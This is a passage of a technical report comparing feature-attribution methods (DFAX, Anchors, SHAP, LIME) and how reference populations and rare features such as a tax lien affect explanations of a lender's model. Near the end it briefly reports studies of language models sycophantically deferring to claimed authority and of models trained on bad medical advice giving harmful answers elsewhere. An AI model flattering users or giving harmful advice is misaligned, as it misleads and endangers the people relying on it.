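With a limit of one feature, the search picks the lien, even though only one applicant in a thousand has one. Frequency would matter only in a tie. With a limit of two, the search adds the balance because that raises the expected score, although the lien alone determines the decision. Wang and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this by looking for the smallest set of features that reaches a required level of sufficiency.

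They compared their method with Anchors on images of handwritten 3s and 5s. Although they set Anchors to a precision of 0.95, its explanations had an average same-decision probability of only 0.66. Their own explanations reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten. The comparison was bound to favour their method, because they estimated these probabilities by sampling from the model of the data that their own search had used, whereas Anchors had used its own altered images. It still shows that a precision guarantee may not carry over to another distribution.

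On census data with 11 features, Anchors did as well as the proposed method, reaching 0.98 with an average of 2.0 features, compared with 0.97 with 2.2. Strict reasons needed 4.3 features. The gain from accepting a small chance of error is therefore better supported than the advantage over Anchors.

Researchers have since generalised the idea. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient reason for any required probability δ and any distribution, and adds a global version that averages the probability over all inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) extends the guarantee from sets of features to linear scores. A linear explanation with weights w applies to every input z with the same weighted sum as the original input x, so that w · z = w · x.

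### DFAX

Li and Ting (2026), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define feature attribution so that a score is valid only if the method computes it from an unmodified dataset drawn from the distribution on which the model operates. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this requirement because they create artificial rows.

Their own method, DFAX, short for Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations, never alters a row. It runs the classifier on the whole dataset and divides the rows into those that received the same prediction as the target and those that did not. For each feature s, it then estimates how common the target's value is in each group and subtracts:

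score(s) = density of the target's value among rows with the same prediction − density among the other rows.

A high score means the value is typical of the predicted class and untypical of the rest. DFAX is fast because it can reuse the stored predictions for every later explanation. In a comparison on three of the datasets, it was faster than all the other methods.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets of tables, text and images, with 520 to 70,000 rows and 7 to 784 features. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For each explanation, they calculated a deletion score by replacing the top-scored features with random noise, one after another, and averaging the model's confidence in its original prediction across the steps. The insertion score is the same average, taken as features are restored. The table gives averages over all ten datasets.

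| Method | Uses only real rows | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX | yes | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME | yes | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | no | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| LINEX | no | 0.529 | 0.633 |
| SLISE | yes | 0.546 | 0.607 |
| MAPLE | yes | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| Random order | – | 0.571 | 0.584 |

DLIME, SLISE and MAPLE fit simple models to real rows near the target. LINEX is related to LIME and is designed to give more stable explanations. DFAX came first or second on nine of the ten datasets. In a separate test on 527 cells from breast tumours, Li and Ting kept the half of the genes each method scored highest and randomised the others. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 95.6% of cells with DFAX and 79.5% with DLIME.

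DFAX's lead is large, but support from the data may not be the reason for it. SLISE and MAPLE also use only real rows, and both did worse than LINEX, which isn't limited to them. Li and Ting suggest this is because the other methods that use only real rows draw on a small part of the dataset.

The tests also seem inconsistent with the definition. Replacing features with noise produces off-distribution inputs, and Li and Ting reject explanations built on such inputs because they consider the model's behaviour there irrelevant. They reply that only the evaluation uses noise, not DFAX itself. That is true, but if the model's behaviour on such inputs is irrelevant to an explanation, it is hard to see why that behaviour should decide which explanation is best.

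Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, measured how unnatural these test inputs can be. They applied deletion and insertion tests to 1,000 photographs and used a standard detector to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The detector scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 when a generative model filled in the missing regions. They blacked out pixels instead of adding noise, so the numbers do not transfer directly to DFAX, but the problem of unnatural inputs is the same.

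DFAX also examines one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present half the time. Each feature is then equally common in both classes and scores zero, although the two together determine every prediction. Conversely, a feature that the model ignores can score highly if it is common in the predicted class.

### A rare value under DFAX

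Li and Ting do not examine rare values separately, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from their formula. Suppose the lender refuses half of all applicants, including everyone with a tax lien, regardless of the rest of their record. Liens occur in 0.1% of rows, which makes them 0.2% of the refused group and 0% of the accepted group. If density is the share of a group's rows with the same value, the lien scores 0.002 − 0 = 0.002. Renters make up 60% of the refused group and 40% of the accepted group, so renting scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

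For a renter with a lien, DFAX would therefore score renting a hundred times higher than the lien, even though the lien alone guaranteed the refusal. The reason is visible when the score is rewritten. With two equally common classes, it equals

2 · P(value) · [ 2 · P(same prediction | value) − 1 ].

The part in square brackets measures how well the value predicts the decision. It is 1 for the lien and 0.2 for renting. DFAX then multiplies this number by the value's frequency, which is 0.001 for the lien and 0.5 for renting.

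The result depends on how DFAX estimates density. By default it uses a Gaussian kernel, which counts nearby values as partial matches. The setting γ controls how close they have to be. Li and Ting first rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1, which puts the two values of a rare binary feature far apart. With a small γ, the kernel still distinguishes having a lien from not having one, but treats renting and not renting as almost the same.

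| γ | Tax lien | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1963 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0078 |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |

At the smallest setting, the order reverses and the lien comes first. Li and Ting used γ = 0.001 for two of their ten datasets, including the film reviews, and larger values for the other eight. They chose each setting for its deletion and insertion scores on a validation set, so whether DFAX favours common or rare values can depend on a setting chosen for another purpose.

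Li and Ting's general defence is that people mostly want to understand a model on the data it operates on, and that knowing its behaviour on all conceivable inputs has few practical uses. This is a good reason to ignore impossible inputs, such as graduates who have not been born. It is a weaker reason to give the lien a low score, because the model has to assess real applicants with liens. Real rows are also enough to establish how much the lien matters, since the refusal rate is 50% overall, 60% among renters and 100% among people with liens. Cohort Shapley uses averages of this kind, and it would score the lien above renting if the two are independent. DFAX gives the lien a low score because it measures which values are typical of refused applicants, and almost no refused applicant has a lien.

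## The case for choosing and stating a reference population

An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan usually has a comparison in mind, perhaps with people whose applications succeeded or with a colleague on the same salary. Shapley scores also depend on a comparison, because they add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for a reference population. Changing the population can therefore change the scores, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Some researchers conclude that no population is right for every purpose, so they want whoever explains a prediction to choose one that fits the question and report it with the scores.

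In 2020, Chen and colleagues took a similar position on the choice between marginal and conditional values. They were responding in part to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which they read as calling the existence of two rival versions an irreconcilable problem. They argued that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and which is preferable depends on the application.

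Marginal values did better in their loan test, but conditional values did better in a second test. They took measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 genes plus some noise. They fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average score under each method. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the dropped genes get marginal values of zero. But part of this advantage came from the choice of model. When the researchers used an elastic net, a related regression that keeps correlated features together, the model spread its weights across correlated genes and marginal values did better.

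### Contrastive explanations

Chen and colleagues considered how to fill in absent features, which is a separate choice from whose values to use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* draws on social science findings that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. The full question is "Why P rather than Q?", even if the person asking leaves out Q.

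Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, built a procedure on this idea. In their example, grading software gives a student's work a B+, and a useful explanation would compare it with work that earned an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everything the class submitted. They argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference inputs deliberately, rather than have the software treat them as a technical setting. Because a marginal score is an average over single references, a user can also inspect the individual comparisons behind it.

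They tried this on a model that predicts default on LendingClub loans, for a borrower with a high income and a default score of 0.28. They assumed that the lender accepts the best 15% of applications, so it would refuse this borrower. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, credit rating, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, the same three features had attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both explanations, at 0.10 and 0.11. Changing the population therefore kept the same main reason but added three others, which together made up almost a third of the gap between the borrower's score and the accepted applicants' average.

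### A rare feature against different populations

The effect can be much larger for a rare feature. In a linear model, a binary feature with weight w and frequency p scores w(1 − p) when present, so a feature that occurs in one row in a thousand scores 0.999w against a natural sample. If someone balances the sample so that half the rows have the feature, it scores 0.5w.

Samples like this can arise by accident, because developers often rebalance training data when the outcome they want to predict is rare. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* used card-fraud data cut down to about one fraud for every ten legitimate payments. A reference sample drawn from such data would contain features associated with fraud too often, which would lower those features' scores when they are present.

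The lender example shows how much the choice of reference population can change the attributions. As before, the lender refuses anyone who scores at least 3, and liens and high balances are independent. The table gives the marginal scores for an applicant with both a lien and a high balance.

| Reference population | Share with a lien | Share with a high balance | Lien's score | Balance's score |
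|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.1% | 50% | 3.996 | 1 |
| Accepted applicants | 0% | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Applicants nearest the cut-off | 0.1% | 99.9% | 3.996 | 0.002 |
| Sample balanced on liens | 50% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Refused applicants | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The lien scores zero against refused applicants because they all have one. This is correct if the question is how this applicant differs from others the lender refused, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the lender refused the loan. The high balance scores almost zero against applicants near the cut-off. Nearly all of them have a high balance and still got the loan, so the balance does not explain why this applicant was refused.

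Sundararajan and Najmi criticised unequal scores for interchangeable features, and Merrick and Taly give another example. Their hiring model outputs 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. In their data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. A man who is a good lifter gets marginal scores of 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model requires both. If every possible reference value is equally likely instead, each feature gets 0.375.

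Uniform sampling, though seemingly neutral, can overrepresent rare values and let one feature dominate the explanation. Merrick and Taly also explained a prediction of low income for a person who, like more than 90% of people in the census dataset, had no capital gains. Nearly every uniformly drawn reference had some capital gain, so that feature scored −0.79 and the others almost nothing. When the references came from the natural population, it scored only −0.03.

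The score of −0.03 is an average of very different comparisons. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the scores they produced, one group with 4.4% of the references gave capital gain a score of −0.70, which accounts for nearly all of the average. A rare feature that the person lacks can therefore matter a great deal in a few comparisons but barely affect the overall score, which is a good reason to report such groups separately.

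### Choosing references by the model's output

A user may still not know which rows fit the question. For the common question of why an output differs from the model's average output, Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes a reference sample of real rows whose outputs are close to that average. A random sample of all rows has roughly that average output, but it mixes rows far above it with rows far below it.

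The procedure selects a fixed number of rows with outputs nearest the target, then shifts the selection toward higher or lower outputs until its mean output is as close to the target as possible. Ordinary SHAP software can use these rows without any change to the algorithm. Hentschel notes that a user could aim for a decision threshold instead of the average. This would fit Shanklin and colleagues' view that a refused applicant needs a comparison with someone close to approval.

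The rule tends to exclude rows that have rare features with large weights, because those features push a row's output away from the average. In the lender's model, the average score is 1.004, and the rows nearest to it score 0 or 2. None of those rows has a lien, so the explanation would attribute the full 4 points to the lien.

Hentschel acknowledges that choosing real reference rows does not keep the calculation realistic, since marginal SHAP still mixes their values with the applicant's. Two other recent methods repair the mixed rows. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares suspicious network traffic with harmless records from the training data, and states this contrast. Its KernelSHAP version corrects each mixed record so that related fields agree before the model processes it.

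Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, base their corrections on the structure of the underlying database. In their example, ordinary SHAP combines a 35-year-old applicant's age with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old's row, and ranks life stage as the top reason for a prediction. RelShap changes the life stage to match the age, and life stage then scores zero while age ranks first. Because the correction changes two features at once, the scores no longer show what each column does alone. The zero could mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses the life-stage column.

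### When the reference sample is small

Most users compare an applicant with a sample, often of 100 rows, rather than a whole population. SHAP's documentation suggested that size, and its KernelSHAP software issued a warning for larger samples. A random sample of 100 rows misses a value with a frequency of 0.001 about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

This hardly matters for an applicant who has a tax lien. The lien scores 4 if the sample contains no liens and 3.96 if it contains one, compared with 3.996 for the full population. The score for a high balance, the common feature, is less stable. In a sample of 100, the share of people with a high balance will usually fall between 40% and 60%, so the score could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

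For applicants without a lien, the error is just as small in points but large relative to the correct score of −0.004. The lien scores 0 if the sample has no liens and −0.04 if it has one. A sample of 100 equally weighted rows can't get closer to the correct score, because it can't represent a frequency between 0% and 1%. These errors add up when someone averages absolute scores over all applicants. The correct average for the lien is 0.008, but the sample will give either 0.004 or 0.044, which could change the lien's position in a global ranking.

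Interactions can make the sample matter more even for applicants who have the rare feature. Suppose the lien adds its 4 points only if the applicant also has a high balance. For someone with both, the lien's score is then 2(1 + q)(1 − p), where p and q are the shares of the sample with a lien and with a high balance. The correct value is about 3, but if sampling error moves q between 40% and 60%, the score ranges from about 2.8 to 3.2.

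A value missing from the reference sample can also hide an interaction. If having a guarantor only cancels the penalty for a lien, the guarantor feature has no effect when the sample contains no liens. Its attribution is then exactly zero for an applicant with a guarantor and no lien, and an auditor might conclude that the model does not use the feature.

Merrick and Taly show how large sampling error can be. They explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. With 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to hour of the day ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set as references, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. They recommend reporting such intervals, which need no extra Shapley calculations because the individual comparisons are already available.

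Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested how the size of the reference sample affects the scores. They used 44,918 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The patient died in 3,958 of them. They trained a neural network to predict death on 70% of the admissions and explained its predictions for the other 30%. For each of several sample sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random reference samples and recalculated all the scores. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of every variable's scores by a factor of between 5 and 23.

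They also used two measures to compare the rankings of variables over all the explained patients. One checks whether adjacent variables in one ranking are also adjacent in another, and the other checks only whether each quarter of both rankings contains the same variables. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings.

| Reference rows | Same neighbours | Same variables in each quarter |
|---|---|---|
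| 100 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

The ranks of the most and least important variables changed less than those of variables in the middle. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of reference rows, so Yuan and colleagues advise using as many as the user has time to run. But their variables were age, vital signs and laboratory results, so the study gives no direct evidence about rare binary features.

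More recently, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at individual predictions in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They separated the variation caused by retraining a model from that caused by rerunning SHAP on the same model, mainly with a new reference sample. They used six model types and three datasets, with 100 reference rows for two datasets and 50 for the smallest.

Retraining caused most of the disagreement on the two small datasets, which had 988 and 392 people, but rerunning SHAP caused most of it on census data with 45,960 people. More training data had made the model stable, but the explanation still relied on 100 rows.

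The three top-ranked features often changed even when the scores moved little, because several features had almost equal scores. In one example, two runs for the same confident credit refusal had no top-three features in common. One run ranked savings, employment history and loan duration highest, and the other ranked checking account, existing credit lines and credit history highest. Rankings were not reliably more stable for confident predictions. Their scores varied less in absolute terms but were also smaller, so features could still swap places. Rerunning SHAP also redraws the feature subsets that KernelSHAP evaluates, so the reference sample may not explain all of these changes.

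Hentschel kept those subsets fixed and found milder effects. The test used a neural network that classifies small images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 random reference samples of 100 images. Scores from different samples differed by about 10% of their typical size, and pairs of explanations shared an average of about 92% of their top ten pixels. Hentschel's own rule always picks the same rows, which removes this variation but not the uncertainty from retraining the model or collecting different training data.

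### What analysts made of the choices

A well-chosen comparison should help the people who read the explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this with eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in absent features. Its 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five risk datasets, including real card payments. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

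The table gives odds ratios. A clarity ratio of 1 matches the average over all the explanations, while a confidence or accuracy ratio of 1 matches the result with no explanation.

| How absent features are filled in | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drawn separately from its own column | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Search for inputs that change the decision | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
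| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Fixed at the mean | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

No version reliably improved participants' accuracy, including the one they found clearest, which draws each absent feature separately. Confidence rose most with the conditional version, the search for inputs that change the decision, and the mean baseline. Because confidence rose without a reliable gain in accuracy, the researchers warn that explanations could lead people to rely too much on a model.

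Participants found the version that uses rows with outputs in a chosen range confusing, even though it had the best average score on an insertion test, at 0.95. This version is the closest to what Merrick and Taly and Hentschel recommend, so the result seems to count against choosing a population by its outputs. However, the study tested the choice of a population without telling participants what that population was. It was blinded and used the same display for every version, so participants did not know which comparison they were looking at. The display also turned scores into short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", without saying whose ages were lower. People might understand such scores better if they were told what the comparison was.

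### Choosing the population to get the answer

A lender that can freely choose the reference population could pick the explanation it prefers. To play down tax liens, it could compare the applicant with other refused applicants and report a score of zero for the liens. Manipulation can also be less obvious. In 2023 work cited by Hwang and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues chose reference samples that hid a feature's importance while each feature's distribution still looked normal.

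*VARSHAP* (2025) makes a related objection, that the population should not affect a local explanation at all. In its experiment, the data changed in a distant region while the model's behaviour around one point stayed the same. SHAP's scores for that point changed considerably, while those from LIME and VARSHAP, the paper's own method, remained stable. The paper calls this a flaw in SHAP, which it is if the scores are supposed to describe only how the model behaves near the applicant. But scores meant to compare the applicant with a population should change when the population changes, and the mistake would be to present them without naming that population.

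Supporters of a stated population can answer the first objection by pointing out that analysts cannot avoid choosing a reference. Hentschel notes that any reference sample implies some comparison, whether or not the analyst intended it. Using all the training rows or a profile of zeros is also a choice.

Stating the population also exposes some abuses. If the lender reports that the applicant scored 6 and the reference group averaged 5, a reader can see that the comparison is with other high-risk people. This check is incomplete because two groups with the same average can give different attribution scores. An auditor would need the reference rows or the exact rule for selecting them, and an applicant is unlikely to get either.

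A rule fixed before anyone has seen the scores would give better protection. A regulator could, for instance, require lenders to compare refused applicants with accepted ones. The regulator would still have to choose between reasonable alternatives, such as all accepted applicants or only those nearest the cut-off. In the lender's model, the high balance scores 1 against the first group and 0.002 against the second, so the rule would determine whether the applicant is told about the high balance.

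## Do methods that ignore the data distribution overrate rare features?

The tax lien stays at the top of the rejected applicant's list against most of the reference populations that a lender might choose. Someone could object to that ranking for three reasons. The method might attribute to the lien an influence that it does not have in the model, which calls for a different method. The method might estimate a real influence badly because too few of its altered inputs contained a lien, in which case more computation can make the estimate more stable. Or the model might have learned the wrong weight from ten liens, in which case an accurate explanation reproduces the model's mistake and only more training data can correct it.

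### Rare words in text classifiers

Text offers the clearest check for false influence, because researchers have worked out what LIME and Anchors return for simple text classifiers. Many of these classifiers use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, instead of raw word counts. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. If Nⱼ of the N documents in a corpus contain word j, its inverse document frequency (IDF) is

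vⱼ = log[(N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)] + 1,

where log is the natural logarithm.

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an exhaustive version of Anchors, which compares all possible rules instead of building one step by step. For a linear classifier with coefficients λⱼ, they showed that the chosen rule includes words in decreasing order of λⱼvⱼ, the coefficient times the IDF, until it is precise enough. Anchors tests a rule on altered copies of the document, where each word outside the rule is removed with probability one half. Adding an occurrence of word j to the rule keeps it in every copy, which raises their average score by λⱼvⱼ/2 and removes the variation that occurrence caused. The proof relies on a normal approximation that is more accurate for documents with more distinct words.

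The IDF can reverse the order of the coefficients, for example when one word appears in one document of a 1,000-document corpus and another appears in 500.

| Documents with the word | IDF | Coefficient | Coefficient × IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 4 | 6.8 |

Anchors picks the rare word first, although its coefficient is only a quarter as large as the common word's. This ranking is faithful because the IDF is part of the classifier. Deleting the rare word lowers the classifier's score by 7.2, and deleting the common word lowers it by 6.8. If a classifier had the same coefficients but used raw counts, its score would fall by 1 without the rare word and by 4 without the common word, and Anchors would pick the common word first. Rarity raises a word's rank here only because the developer chose an input that gives rare words more weight.

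For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficient with the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes with the word's TF-IDF value. They tested this rule but did not prove it. In 2023 they trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on three collections of reviews, then compared each anchor's words with the same number of top words in the rule's predicted ranking. The overlap (shared words divided by all the words in either set) averaged between 0.45 and 0.76, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for predictions with a confidence below 0.75. When a classifier is very confident, many short anchors are precise enough, and the standard software chooses among them more or less at random.

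That software does favour the rare word in one situation, when either word in the table would be enough on its own to fix the prediction. If Anchors maximised coverage over the corpus, it would choose the common word, which covers half the documents, over the rare word, which covers one in a thousand. But the default code looks for the shortest rule, and both rules are one word long. The exhaustive version then breaks the tie by precision, which favours the rare word. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, add that measuring coverage on the altered copies would make no difference, since under this sampling the shortest rule also has the largest coverage. Neither rule reports a false influence, because both describe the classifier correctly, but the reader gets the rule that applies to one document rather than the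 one that applies to 500.

Anchors can misreport a classifier because a word is repeated within a document. Lopardo and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts a positive review only if both "very" and "good" are present. If the review contains "very" five times, an altered copy loses all five with probability 1/32. The rule "good" therefore has a precision of about 0.97, which exceeds the required 0.95, so Anchors omits "very" even though the prediction depends on it. Lopardo and Garreau note that LIME gives the two words equal weight, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. The error in Anchors favours the word that is less frequent in the review, regardless of how frequent either word is in the dataset.

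Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered copies grows. If LIME weights near and distant copies about equally, the coefficient for word j is approximately proportional to

E[f | word j kept] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k kept],

where f is the model's output, d is the number of distinct words in the document and the sum runs over the other words. A word therefore scores highly if the output is higher when that word survives than when other words do. For a linear classifier, this becomes

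βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ,

where φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value after rescaling the document's values so that their squares add up to 1. The factor is above 1 because deleting some words raises the rescaled values of those that remain. The derivation assumes equal weights for all copies, but the formula also matched LIME's output closely at its default setting.

The rescaling divides the values for both words in the table by the same number, so LIME also ranks the rare word slightly ahead, as the classifier does. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, whatever their frequencies. The marginal Shapley value for the tax lien in the lender's model is 3.996, close to the 4 points that the model adds. None of these results supports the claim that the methods assign rare features influence that they lack in the model.

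Rarity does not make LIME's text scores noisier either. LIME deletes words at random, so every word survives in about half of the 5,000 copies, and LIME has as much data on the rarest word as on the most common one. The scores can still be unreliable for other reasons. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient for "came" in one review was negative when LIME gave most weight to copies very close to the original, and positive when it also counted more distant copies.

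### Rare values in tables

For tables, LIME's treatment of a rare value depends on whether the column is numerical or categorical. By default, LIME divides each numerical column into four bins at its quartiles. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), for each altered row, LIME picks one of the column's bins with equal probability and draws a value from inside it. It then fits its linear model to a yes-or-no feature that records whether the drawn value is in the same bin as the original value from the row being explained. The feature is therefore "yes" in about a quarter of the samples.

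Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's scores for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients, so a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also found misleading artefacts in LIME's explanations of models that divide the data into regions, such as decision trees.

The bins can make LIME underrate a rare numerical value. In a model that adds up separate terms, a feature's score is the average output in the applicant's bin minus the average output in the other three. Suppose a model adds 4 points for debts above the 99.9th percentile and nothing for smaller debts. Such debts make up 0.4% of the top bin. If LIME's samples follow the data within that bin, the average contribution there is 0.016, compared with 0 in the other bins. LIME would therefore give debt a score of 0.016 for an applicant whose debt added 4 points.

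Categories work differently, because LIME draws them at their training frequencies, so the lien's coefficient depends on the five or so altered rows that contain one. In an ordinary regression with n rows, the coefficient of an independent yes-or-no feature has a standard error of about

σ / √(n · p · (1 − p)),

where p is the share of rows with the feature and σ is the typical size of the errors that the linear model leaves. The table applies this formula to LIME's default of 5,000 samples. Its last column shows the average score for a category that really adds 4 points.

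| Share with the category | Rows with it | Standard error | Average score for a true 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.03σ | 4.00 |
| 10% | 500 | 0.05σ | 3.99 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.14σ | 3.92 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.45σ | 3.33 |

The standard error for the rarest category is about 16 times that for the most common one. To give both the same precision, LIME would need about 1.25 million samples instead of 5,000.

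The scores in the last column fall because LIME uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg treat this penalty as negligible because the default sample is large. That is reasonable for the quartile bins of numerical features, the only features they analyze, but with five liens in the sample, the penalty removes about a sixth of the lien's score. LIME also gives distant rows less weight. The table ignores this weighting, which would make both problems slightly worse.

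LIME therefore underrates a rare category on average. But noise in a single run can push the score in either direction, so a category that the model ignores may appear important by chance. This risk depends on how well the linear model fits. It is zero for the lender's model, which only adds points, but most models are more complex. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied LIME to a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on census data. With the default bins, LIME's linear model explained a median of 62% of the variation in the forest's outputs. At that level of fit, the standard error would be about 0.27 standard deviations of the output for a one-in-a-thousand category, compared with 0.02 for a category that half the people share.

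The charge of noisy estimates is therefore correct for rare categories under LIME, but the noise arises because LIME samples categories at their real frequencies, not because it ignores the data distribution. If LIME sampled liens and no liens equally often, as it does the four bins of a numerical column, the lien's score would be as precise as that of any other feature with two values. KernelSHAP avoids this problem for applicants who have a lien because it copies the applicant's own value into about half of its mixed rows. But nearly all of those rows take their other values from people without liens, so the objection to off-distribution inputs is especially strong for rare features that interact with others.

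### Noise in scores for common features

LIME's scores can be unstable even without rare categories. *S-LIME* (2021) showed this on breast cancer data by explaining the same prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered rows each time. LIME selected five features per run, but only three appeared consistently. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, still lists instability among LIME's five main problems, along with linear models that fit the original model poorly.

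Patel's study shows how to separate a real change in a score from this noise. Patel measured how scores change when a developer groups ages into bins. Patel trained the random forest only once, then replaced each age with the midpoint of one of 3, 5 or 10 bins. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, which gave six versions. Patel explained the same 120 predictions for every version. To measure the noise, Patel also reran each method on the original ages with new random draws.

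KernelSHAP's scores for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise in all six versions. LIME's changes exceeded its noise in only two versions, both with three bins. Without the reruns, LIME's changes in the other four could have been mistaken for effects of the binning. When Patel expressed each score as a share of the explanation's total, LIME was about five times noisier than KernelSHAP.

The rankings were much more stable than the scores. In every binned version, the median rank correlation with the original explanation was at least 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete. Two LIME runs on the original ages agreed less, with a correlation of 0.944. This comparison favors the binned versions because they shared random draws with the original explanation and the reruns did not.

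Binning also changes how common a value is. With three bins holding equal numbers of people, everyone aged 44 to 90 was assigned an age of 67, so an 88-year-old no longer had a rare age. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning the model's input gives the same scores as binning both the person's age and the reference sample. KernelSHAP's scores therefore changed because the age and the reference sample changed, not because of errors. Patel did not test rare categories, for which LIME's sampling noise should be larger than it was for age.

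### Measured links between word frequency and scores

Exact formulas exist only for simple models, so for language models researchers have measured whether rare words get higher scores. In *Towards Explainability in NLP*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022) applied SHAP to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using 1,000 test examples from each of three datasets. They compared the training-set frequencies of the highest-scoring 30% of words with those of all words of the same part of speech. The high-scoring words often had a lower mean frequency, but the medians showed no obvious difference and the results varied between models and datasets. The researchers concluded that there was no certain relationship.

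Comparing words of the same part of speech was a good precaution because function words, such as "the" and "of", are very common and often contribute little to a prediction. Rare words could therefore score higher on average even if rarity itself had no effect. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) found that content words, such as nouns and adjectives, had higher and more varied scores than function words in three language models. That comparison cannot separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of its meaning.

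Other results count against a general tendency to overrate rare tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) used Integrated Gradients to find which parts of a prompt push a model towards agreeing with a claimed authority. It scored 2.44 million tokens. In all five models, the largest negative scores went mostly to punctuation, function words and formatting, which are among the most common tokens.

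Rare words may also get more variable scores without getting higher ones. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) found that Integrated Gradients scores for words in newspaper crime stories varied most among low-frequency words. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in importance, since a rare word can be either decisive or irrelevant. If each word's score is an average over its occurrences, some of the variation would also come from averaging fewer scores for rare words.

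Rare tokens can easily get high scores from a method meant to measure something else. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) investigated why language models trained on bad medical advice start to give harmful answers on other subjects. It scored each token in the training responses by how much the training had raised its probability. Words that express too much certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", were far more common among the top-scoring tokens than in the data as a whole. But the scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, a measure of how unlikely each token was under the original model.

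Masud and Parvez therefore compared tokens with similar surprisal. In a Llama model, words of certainty were still overrepresented by a median factor of 1.86. In a Qwen model, the factor was only 1.10, so the apparent overrepresentation of confident language in that model was mostly due to the tokens being unlikely. These scores describe training tokens, not the inputs to a prediction, but studies of input scores also need to control for surprisal.

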